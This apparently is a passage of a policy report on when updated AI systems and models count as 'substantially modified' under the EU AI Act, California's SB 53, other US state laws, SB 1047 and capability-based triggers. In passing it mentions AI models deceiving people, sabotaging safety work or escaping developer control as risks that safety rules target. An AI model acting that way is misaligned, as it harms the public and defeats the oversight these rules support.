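A broad plan can be justified. If a provider has tested its system for every type of job, there is little reason to test it again when a customer moves from hiring cashiers to hiring managers. A plan becomes a problem when it names a change without limiting its effects. One that permits "upgrades to the underlying model" would cover almost any change, and the provider couldn't have assessed the result in advance. A notified body may object to such a plan for a medical device, but the provider of a hiring tool approves its own plan, and an authority might see it only after something has gone wrong.

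The limits also need to cover the total change since the first assessment, not just the change in each update. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 11% of qualified women when the provider first assesses it. The provider's plan is to retrain it every month, letting the gap grow by up to half a percentage point each time. After a year, the gap could reach seven points, even though every update followed the plan. A plan that kept the total gap below two points would prevent this.

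The wording of Article 3(23) favors a limit on total change, because it refers to the *initial* conformity assessment, not to the last version. This makes it stricter than the code of practice for general-purpose models, which allows each version to serve as the reference for the next. CERRE suggests that providers also check periodically whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to their costs.

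CERRE advises more generally that routine updates should stay outside the rules, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach, were among the members that supported or contributed to its series of papers. The argument is still sound for updates that fix errors, but it is weaker for a new underlying model, which can change how a system treats every applicant.

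### The hiring tool

CERRE applies the rules to a retailer that buys an AI system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department later also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion. The department gives the system performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or test it, and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos.

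The system has a new purpose, new kinds of data and a new function. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't anticipate them. Because the retailer made the changes, it would become the provider and have to assess the modified system.

CERRE also describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify. Some of the arguments in the table are CERRE's, and others follow from the wording of the Act.

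| Change | Who makes it | Why it might be substantial | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for all jobs | Retailer | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs | The software is the same, and its purpose is still recruitment |
| Retraining it on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Results may shift between demographic groups | The data is of the same kind, and the vendor could have planned for this |
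| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor provided these settings |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Accuracy changes significantly | The vendor could have planned for upgrades |

Using the tool for jobs at every level probably changes its intended purpose, because the vendor described it as only for entry-level jobs. But Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", and the retailer has changed only how it uses the tool. CERRE thinks moving from one purpose listed in Annex III to another is clearly substantial, and asks the Commission for guidance on expanding a system's use within one listed purpose.

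The settings are easier to deal with. A vendor that lets customers adjust the scoring weights should expect them to do so, and can test the whole permitted range in advance. If it tested only the default settings, it has a weak case for claiming it assessed the others.

Replacing the underlying model is the most important case, because vendors will have to do it regularly. The special rule for learning systems applies to systems that adapt automatically, not to systems whose vendor installs a different model. The vendor therefore has to rely on having planned the change at the first assessment, but it can't have tested a model that didn't exist then.

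The vendor could, however, have planned how to test a new model. For example, the assessment might require the vendor to run any new model on 10,000 past applications and adopt it only if error rates for each demographic group stay within stated limits. This would be a reasonable plan because the vendor would have set the acceptable results in advance, but no court or final Commission guideline has confirmed that it would be enough.

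With Anthropic's 60 days' notice, a vendor may have little time to choose a replacement, test it and possibly complete a new conformity assessment. A developer could also change the model behind an existing name without any action by the vendor. The definition of substantial modification doesn't require the provider to have made the change itself, so the vendor might have to reassess its tool because of another company's update.

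Vendors can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of a model where the developer offers one, and by negotiating for early notice of changes. The amended Article 25(4) helps by requiring companies that supply AI models for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

The same update can also count as producing something new under one of the EU's two sets of rules but not the other. Switching a hiring tool between two versions of what the Commission counts as one general-purpose model could be a substantial modification of the tool. Conversely, a newly pre-trained model could replace an old one in a simple tool without affecting the tool's compliance. This is sensible because the model developers' duties concern the model's general risks, while the vendor's duties concern how the hiring tool treats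 job applicants.

### One hospital update that affects several systems

The hiring tool is a single system. CERRE's other main example is a hospital that uses four, each from a different vendor and each with its own purpose:

- The *risk scorer* estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications in the 30 days after surgery.
- The *anesthesia adviser* suggests doses during surgery and is more cautious with patients whom the risk scorer rates as high-risk.
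- The *ward monitor* warns staff when a patient's condition gets worse. It uses stricter alert thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to avoid too many false alarms.
- The *bed planner* uses the ward monitor's results to help allocate intensive-care and ward beds and to plan discharges.

The risk scorer's vendor then recalibrates it on data from a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for this kind of update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the anesthesia adviser and the ward monitor now receive scores that mean something different from those their vendors used in testing.

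Suppose the update corrects an elderly patient's risk score from 12% to 8%. If the ward monitor treats patients above 10% as high-risk, it will now use looser thresholds for this patient and may warn staff later than before. The new score may be more accurate, but the ward monitor's vendor chose the 10% cutoff using the old scores. The bed planner then relies on these possibly delayed warnings.

Nobody has substantially modified any of the four systems, yet together they may have become less safe. CERRE finds no clear answer in the Act about where the modification took place or who is responsible for it. One might treat the four as a single system that the hospital has assembled. The hospital could then become its provider, but few hospitals are equipped to assess software from four vendors.

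A more practical approach would be to make each vendor state which versions of other systems it has tested its product with. The risk scorer's update plan could then require its vendor to warn the hospital before the meaning of a score changes, and the hospital could delay the update until the other vendors had checked their thresholds. The Act already requires providers to monitor their systems after release and to agree with suppliers on the information they need. But CERRE finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies should notify one another of modifications.

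### Systems with no first assessment

Whether a modification counts as substantial depends on how the changed system compares with the one its provider originally assessed. Providers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT usually haven't done this assessment, because they don't sell the systems for a high-risk purpose. When they add a new ability, there is usually no assessed version to compare the changed system with.

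The rules work reasonably well if a company deliberately builds a high-risk tool on a general-purpose system. CERRE gives the example of a company that writes a prompt for ranking CVs and connects it to a chatbot through an online service. By giving the system a high-risk purpose, the company becomes its provider and must carry out a conformity assessment. Later changes to the recruiting tool can then be compared with that assessment.

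The rules are harder to apply when the way people use a system changes gradually. A company might give all its employees a general assistant, and HR staff might start using it to summarize CVs. Some might then ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. At some point the assistant may become part of the selection process, although nobody has modified it or decided to use it for hiring. CERRE describes a similar problem at a university where teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade students' work themselves.

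A low threshold could make many ordinary employers and universities providers of high-risk systems by accident, while a high one could let companies use general assistants for decisions that would require a full assessment if made with specialized software. The draft classification guidelines lean toward broad coverage. Simon and colleagues report that contract terms forbidding high-risk uses won't be enough on their own if a provider's other materials suggest it intends such uses.

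Agents add another difficulty because they can choose some of their own steps. CERRE considers a general-purpose system that gains the ability to plan and use other software. A manager might ask it to deal with a staff shortage, and it might search applications and rank candidates without anyone asking for a ranking. Article 25 is written for cases where a person or company changes a system's purpose, so it doesn't clearly assign responsibility here.

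The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines also cover connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would help an authority decide whether an agent is high-risk, but the authority would still lack a first assessment to compare later versions with. The EU could require providers to record what their agents can do in the areas listed in Annex III, and to review that record after each major update. This would give authorities a baseline without requiring a full conformity assessment of every general-purpose assistant.

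### The postponed deadlines

Providers don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Digital Omnibus postponed them until December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It also moved AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which has its own, similar definition of substantial modification.

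The European Commission promised in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* to publish guidelines on substantial modification during 2026. It doesn't appear to have published them by early December. Providers have at least a year before the first deadline, but those designing systems now need to know what their first assessment should cover.

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. Other older systems have no final deadline, whereas older general-purpose models must comply by August 2027.

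The Omnibus explains that this rule applies to a "type and model" of system. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling others of the same design. A vendor could sell a new hiring tool to one customer in November 2027, then offer the same design to everyone else for years without a conformity assessment. This creates a clear opportunity for re-versioning, because a system first released a few weeks later would have to comply immediately.

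A "significant change" in design isn't quite the same as a substantial modification. An older system had no initial assessment under the Act, so its provider can't argue that it planned a change in that assessment. The rule for older systems also refers only to changes in design. If a private company started using an older hiring tool for promotions without altering the software, the tool might remain exempt despite its new purpose.

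EU medical-device law offers a useful precedent. Some older devices can stay on the market with certificates issued under earlier laws, as long as their makers don't change them significantly. An EU group of medical-device regulators has published a flowchart and examples of software changes that do and don't count as significant. CERRE recommends this guidance as a model for substantial modifications, but the guidance fits the AI Act's rule for older systems even more closely.

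The exemption gives providers a reason not to change old systems, even when changes would make them more accurate or fair. But a vendor that depends on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to avoid changes for long. Once the developer retires the model, the vendor has to install a new one or withdraw its product. If authorities treat the replacement as a significant design change, many older AI tools will lose their exemption within a year or two. If they don't, a tool could keep its exemption long after the vendor has replaced the underlying model.

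## "New or substantially modified" models in US state laws

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, and large developers write their own test for when a modification is substantial. The EU does define a similar term, "substantial modification", for high-risk systems, though the definition is hard to apply.

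### The transparency report

The duty arises when a developer deploys a model. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), that means letting outsiders use, change or copy a frontier model, or build it into other software. Giving them access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. The developer then goes through four steps:

1. It checks whether the model is a frontier model, counting the compute behind any earlier model it modified.
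2. It decides whether the release is a new model, a substantially modified version of an old one, or neither. If neither, it owes no report.
3. If it owes a report, it publishes one on its website before the release or at the same time.
4. If it is a large frontier developer, it adds summaries of its risk assessments.

| Every frontier developer includes | Large frontier developers add summaries of |
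|---|---|
| Its website address and a way for people to contact it | Its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model |
| The model's release date | The results of those assessments |
| The languages and types of output the model supports | How far outside evaluators took part |
| Intended uses, and general restrictions on use | Other steps it took to follow its safety framework for this model |

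The first column amounts to a product description, and a company could copy most of it from one version to the next. The useful safety information is in the second column. A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

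Developers can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain the redactions. The legislature set no minimum for the assessments. A large developer summarizes whatever its own framework calls for, so the report will be short if the framework requires little testing of updated models.

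### What the statute leaves open

A developer must publish the same report for a new model as for a substantially modified one, so it only needs to decide whether a change is too small to require a report. If the change is too small, the public doesn't get an account of that version's risks. But the release is still a frontier model, so the developer's safety framework continues to apply and the developer must still report critical safety incidents.

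The text of SB 53 gives few clues about whether a change outside a model's weights can count as a substantial modification. It defines an AI model broadly, as a "system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That definition could cover a system prompt or a safety filter. But elsewhere the law refers to a frontier model "in combination with other software", which suggests that the surrounding software is separate from the model. On this narrower reading, a company could give a model powerful new tools without being required to produce a report.

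Another California law, AB 2013, does define the phrase. It requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. It counts a new version, release or other update as a substantial modification if it materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. Most of the named releases of 2026 would probably meet that test, since developers advertise them as better than their predecessors. The official summary of SB 53 opens by describing this older law, so a court might borrow its definition. A court might instead decide that the legislature meant something else, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain their own test.

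A large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also produce the basic report, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders might not know how they make that decision.

California's annual review is unlikely to settle the matter, because "substantially modified" isn't among the definitions that the Department of Technology must consider updating.

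### The developers' own criteria

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. xAI published a framework dated December 30, stating that it complied with the law (xAI, 2025), and issued a new version in June (xAI, 2026). OpenAI released a framework for both California and the EU on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026).

In April, Google and Meta updated their main safety frameworks, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Both companies present these as general safety policies, so it is less certain that either would rely on its framework in California.

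| Developer | What it has published about updated models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The announcement of its framework gives no criterion. It does recommend that a federal law require developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified". |
| OpenAI | It will update a model's report if it has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" its grounds for accepting the risks. This applies to models "subject to the EU AI Act". |
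| Google DeepMind | It assesses a later version again if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes this could undermine its grounds for accepting the risks. |
| Meta | The April announcement promises reports on risks, test results and deployment decisions, with no criterion for modified versions. |
| xAI | It "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. |

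Google DeepMind has the clearest test, and the only one in the table that uses the term "substantial modification". Like the European Commission, it treats versions that come mainly from one foundational training run as the same model. It then compares each new version with the last fully assessed one, which prevents the gradual drift that the EU's code of practice allows. Suppose a fully assessed version completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and three later versions complete 45%, 50% and 55%. Google would compare the 55% version with the 40% version and find a gain of 15 percentage points. Comparing it with the 50% version would show a gain of only five.

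The test is still fairly narrow. It depends on gains in capability, so a version with the same abilities but weaker safeguards wouldn't meet it. Google usually checks for these gains after a round of post-training, which could miss an improvement from a new tool. Meeting the test leads to another internal assessment, but the framework doesn't tie this to a public report, which California requires. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, concluded that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

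OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the EU's code of practice closely, including the example of a model whose capabilities change materially through further post-training. The framework applies this rule only to models under the EU AI Act and has no separate test for California. This limit may matter little in practice, because any model above California's compute threshold is also above the EU's. It would matter for a version that OpenAI released in the United States but not in Europe.

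xAI's approach has become harder for outsiders to check. Its first framework included two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. Neither limit defined a substantial modification, but an outsider could at least have asked whether an update had moved a model closer to them. The June version has no such figures.

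California's attorney general could argue that OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks are incomplete under the statute because neither explains when a modification is large enough to require a report in California. The companies could answer that the statute requires them only to describe how they "approach" that question, and that their passages on updated models are enough.

A criterion's legal force also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance framework and a separate safety policy that can go further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has its own chapter on risk reports and outside review. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for violating its compliance framework. If a company puts a strict test for new versions only in its voluntary policy, it can ignore that test without violating the framework, although it still can't mislead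 the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Reports on small version numbers

Some minor-version releases in 2026 got their own reports. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. Anthropic published one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September, and the model's page in Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists its release date, types of input and output, and acceptable uses, much as SB 53 requires. These two examples suggest that both companies are willing to report on smaller releases as well as major generations, though they don't show that every release got a report.

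It is less clear whether Grok 4.6 counts as new or substantially modified. According to xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, the company made it from a saved version of Grok 4.5 through more post-training and fine-tuning, partly on anonymized data from the coding tool Cursor. The EU requires providers to publish such a summary, and xAI updated it for the new version. The summary describes training data, so it couldn't replace a California report on catastrophic risks. xAI's framework doesn't settle whether California required such a report for Grok 4.6.

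Updates without a new name, such as the snapshots that OpenAI puts behind "chat-latest", are the hardest to notice. A customer who saw no new product would have no obvious reason to look for a report. If OpenAI considered one of those snapshots a minor change, SB 53 wouldn't require it to announce or explain that decision.

### Arguments for and against self-definition

Developers know far more about their models than a legislature does. They know what data went into an update, can test the update before release, and can adapt their criteria quickly. A statute written in 2023 around fine-tuning compute would have missed much of the effect of reasoning training. Using version numbers instead would give companies a reason to change their numbering. Anthropic makes a similar argument for flexible transparency rules, warning against locking in technical approaches "that may not make sense over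 time".

Flexibility also avoids unnecessary reports. If a developer corrects a translation error, writing a new summary of the model's biological risks would waste effort, and many nearly identical reports would make the important ones harder to find.

The main objection is that the company that would have to write the report also decides whether one is required. A report takes time, may reveal weaknesses and gives critics something to quote. A developer under pressure from competitors can choose a vague criterion and interpret it after seeing the test results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Without a numerical threshold or an outside check, it is hard to show that a company misapplied its own criterion.

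An early dispute over SB 53 shows how this can happen, although it concerned safeguards rather than modified versions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

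OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It had said in the model's system card that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

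Whoever was right, OpenAI clarified its rule in the same document that announced the model the rule applied to. A company could clarify "substantially modified" in the same way. But the dispute also shows why a report on a small release is useful. Outsiders could challenge OpenAI's risk rating and reasoning because the system card included both. If OpenAI had decided that version 5.3 was too minor for a report, outsiders would have had much less information.

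A legislature could set a minimum requirement while keeping most of the flexibility. For example, it could require a one-page notice for every version released to the public, stating what changed and why the developer does or doesn't consider the change substantial. The developer's test would still determine whether a full report is required, but outsiders would see each decision.

### What limits a developer's choice

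SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that knew an update had greatly improved a model's ability to help make weapons would risk breaking the law if it told the public that nothing important had changed.

The law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception doesn't cover a missing report, so the attorney general could bring a case against a developer that honestly but wrongly thought a report unnecessary. The developer would answer that it had applied its published test. If the test was vague, the court would have to decide what "substantially modified" means with little help from the statute.

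Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report but don't face this penalty.

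The attorney general also has to find out about the update. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the authorities. Some of them are likely to know why their company considered a change minor, which makes them a better source than a comparison of public version numbers.

Developers can change their criteria at any time. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could adopt looser criteria on March 1, release an updated model without a report on March 5, and publish the new criteria on March 31. Until then, the public would judge the release by the old criteria. Requiring developers to publish looser criteria before using them would fix this.

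### New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act has followed California's text closely since the March 2026 amendments, and it uses the same undefined phrase, "substantially modified", to determine when a developer must report on a modified model. The biggest practical difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York also has a new office for these developers in its Department of Financial Services. If that office issued rules or guidance on substantial modifications, companies would have an outside standard for the first time.

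*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

Only Illinois adds annual independent audits, starting in 2028. These may or may not test a developer's criterion for "new or substantially modified", depending on what the auditors compare it with. If they check whether a company followed its own framework, they could ask for a list of every version it released, find those without reports and see whether the company applied its criterion consistently. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a year's list would have about 15 new models, plus any unnamed updates. Giving auditors this list would be an improvement because outsiders can't compile it themselves.

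But auditors who check only for consistency would have to pass a company that applied a lenient criterion correctly. If the framework contained no criterion, they could report the omission but would have nothing to test individual decisions against. Illinois would need auditors to judge whether the criterion itself is adequate, perhaps by running the company's risk evaluations on a sample of versions the company considered minor. An annual audit will also often come after the developer has replaced the model. The audit can still correct the company's future decisions, but customers will have gone without a report they should have had at release.

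### "Material modification" in the federal draft

The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, uses the term "material modification" rather than California's "substantially modified", and the difference could be significant. "Substantial" can suggest a large change, while lawyers usually call a fact material if it could affect someone's decision. A few hours of fine-tuning that removed a model's safeguards would be a small change by most technical measures, but it would matter to a regulator.

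The term also appears in SB 53's rule for counting compute, where it helps determine whether a model is large enough for the law to cover. If Congress used the same term to decide when a developer must report again, companies might argue that the term refers mainly to further training and that new tools or prompts don't count. Congress could prevent this by listing the kinds of changes that count and specifying which earlier version they are measured from.

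Congress could also displace the state laws and replace California's approach with a federal definition. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a narrow federal definition could reduce the number of reports.

### How SB 1047 covered modified copies

California's legislature had tried a different approach in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have placed duties on the developer of a "covered model", which had to cost more than $100 million and use more than 10^26 operations to train. Many of those duties would have extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning.

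The fine-tuning limit was 3 × 10^25 operations. A copy tuned with less compute than that was a derivative of the original. A copy tuned with at least that much, at a cost of more than $10 million, was a covered model in its own right, and the company that tuned it took on a developer's duties for it. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute limit.

Suppose company A trains a covered model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and company B fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 at a cost of $20 million. B's version would have been a derivative, and A would have had to account for it in its safeguards. If B had instead used 9 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $90 million, it would have become the developer of a new covered model. Under the EU's one-third rule, the same modification doesn't make B a provider, because the EU's limit rises with the compute used to train the original.

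The duties also went well beyond disclosure. Before releasing a covered model, its developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to be able to shut down any derivatives it controlled and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The penalty for a violation that caused serious harm could reach 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum for a first violation would be $10 million.

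Critics objected that a developer can't control what other people do with a model once its weights are public. A company considering an open release would have had to anticipate harmful fine-tuning by others, and keeping the weights private might have been the safest legal choice. Supporters could answer that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that the developer is best placed to test how easily others can remove the model's safeguards.

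After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose June 2025 report shaped SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with transparency as its main tool. SB 53 dropped the duty of care, and with it a developer's responsibility for versions that other companies make. It also dropped a useful rule that automatically treated a slightly modified copy as a derivative. That rule would have stopped a developer from escaping the duty of care by deciding that an update was minor.

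SB 1047 would still have missed some successors. It defined derivatives as copies of a covered model, and a model distilled from a covered model isn't a copy because it has its own weights. The developer would have had duties for the distilled model only if that model had itself crossed the compute and cost thresholds.

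## Rules triggered by what a model can do

A *capability trigger* applies a rule once a model can do a specified thing or reaches a specified level of ability, however the developer built it. It could therefore cover distilled models, which can stay below every compute threshold and still do most of what their teacher models can. The EU uses a capability trigger alongside its compute threshold, and two American measures from 2026 rely on capability triggers. The main weakness is that somebody has to test the model first, usually the developer, who may prefer not to know the result.

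### Three ways to set the bar

Lawmakers can base a rule on a fixed ability. Executive Order 14110 did this in its main definition, with a compute test as an interim substitute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the definition covered large, broadly trained models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do these things, even if the developer had added safeguards.

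A rule can also measure a model's capability against that of other models. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The clause was meant to cover later models that reached the same level with less compute. After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the clause and added a $100 million cost floor, which exempted cheaper models even if they exceeded the compute threshold.

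The third option is to let an authority decide about each model. This is the most flexible, but the authority has to know that the model exists and have enough evidence to judge it.

| Trigger | Example | When it covers a successor | What happens to an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ability | Executive Order 14110's main definition | When the successor has the ability | Stays covered |
| Level relative to the best models | "High-impact capabilities" in the EU | When it matches the best models of its time | Could drop out as other models improve |
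| Designation | A European Commission decision | When the Commission designates it | Stays covered until the Commission changes its decision |

### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The AI Act's stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have them. The European Commission expects the required level to change as models improve, and doesn't tie it to any fixed set of abilities.

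The guidelines don't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a model has to match them in every area. For example, a model could match the best at programming but be years behind in biology.

Under the Act, a model comes under the stricter rules as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. A distilled model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would qualify immediately if it matched the best models. But its provider wouldn't have to notify the Commission, because the duty to notify depends on the compute threshold, or on the one-third test when another company modifies a systemic-risk model, until the Commission adds other criteria by delegated act. The Commission also still has to specify the tests and benchmarks for measuring high-impact capabilities. Without them, the provider could plausibly argue that it had no clear way to know the rules applied.

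### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It would usually try to show that the model is less capable than the best models. It should provide benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size, design, training data and expected use of tools.

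The Commission then decides whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the stricter duties end on the day it informs the provider.

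This should become easier for ordinary models as the frontier advances. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold, but the largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 40 times as much. The smaller model's provider would have a good argument that it isn't among the most advanced. The moving standard can therefore exempt some of the models that a fixed compute threshold covers unnecessarily, although the Commission's small staff would have to examine each case.

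A provider can also accept that its model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. For example, if a model can give detailed help with making a dangerous virus, a filter that blocks such answers helps the provider meet its duty to reduce risk but doesn't remove that duty. This rule is sensible for models that change often, because the next update could weaken the filter without changing anything else.

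### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of registered users. A small model with a very large audience could therefore qualify even if it wasn't the best at any task.

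The stricter duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision to designate a model. If the Commission took six months to designate a distilled model, the provider would have none of these duties during that time and might already be preparing a replacement. The designation should cover later versions from the same pre-training run, because the Commission treats them as one model. A newly pre-trained replacement would need its own designation.

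The Commission can also designate a model whose provider exceeded the compute threshold and failed to notify. But in that case the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, and the provider may be fined.

The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designation, or any case in which a provider rebutted the presumption, so it is unclear how much evidence either would take.

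### Older models as the bar rises

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP might be among the best in early 2025 but no longer match the most advanced models by late 2026. It would still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities because its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, even though on a literal reading it has lost them. The Commission's practice of judging a model at the time of notification also suggests that progress by competitors doesn't automatically release a model from the rules.

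If the Commission designates a model for its capabilities or impact, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving new reasons why the model no longer poses systemic risk. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later. The guidelines describe no similar procedure for a model covered through the compute presumption. Its provider might have to persuade the Commission informally, go to court or withdraw the model.

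If a law is meant to guard against a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, a trigger based on a fixed level of ability works better than the EU's definition because it keeps covering older models that still have that ability.

Ending coverage of older models makes more sense if the law's purpose is to monitor models that nobody understands yet. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares this with the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which has special rules for "new" chemicals, those not on a government list of substances already manufactured in the country. A similar AI law would cover a model until regulators understood its risks, rather than until a competitor released something better. But the regulator would have to decide when it understood a model well enough to stop covering it, and whether that understanding still applied to an updated version.

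### When companies retest a successor

Developers' own safety frameworks also use capability triggers. For example, a company may promise stronger safeguards once a model can give meaningful help with biological weapons. Full testing takes weeks, so each company needs a rule for deciding which successors require it.

An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a fairly mechanical rule that required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months' worth of post-training and similar improvements. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so doubling both the number of operations and the efficiency of training gives a fourfold increase.

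The two parts of that rule would have produced a similar schedule at recent rates of progress. If each year training compute grows fivefold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year and quadruples in about six months (log 4 / log 15 ≈ 0.51 years). At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about seven models in that time.

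Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on regular risk reports. When the company releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must explain how the new model affects the report's analysis. Google DeepMind reassesses a new version only if it has become more capable, while OpenAI's rule for models under the EU AI Act also covers other changes that undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risks.

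These newer rules target risk better, since a small amount of training can matter more than a large one. But a company has to know something about a successor's abilities before it can decide whether to test them fully. If its quick tests miss an improvement, it may never run the longer tests that would have found it. Anthropic's old six-month limit didn't have this problem. The EU's code of practice similarly requires updated reports on the most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. A company could also set a maximum time between full assessments.

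### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It set up a voluntary government review for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* describes the order as a response to models that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities at scale, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

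The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies.
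4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

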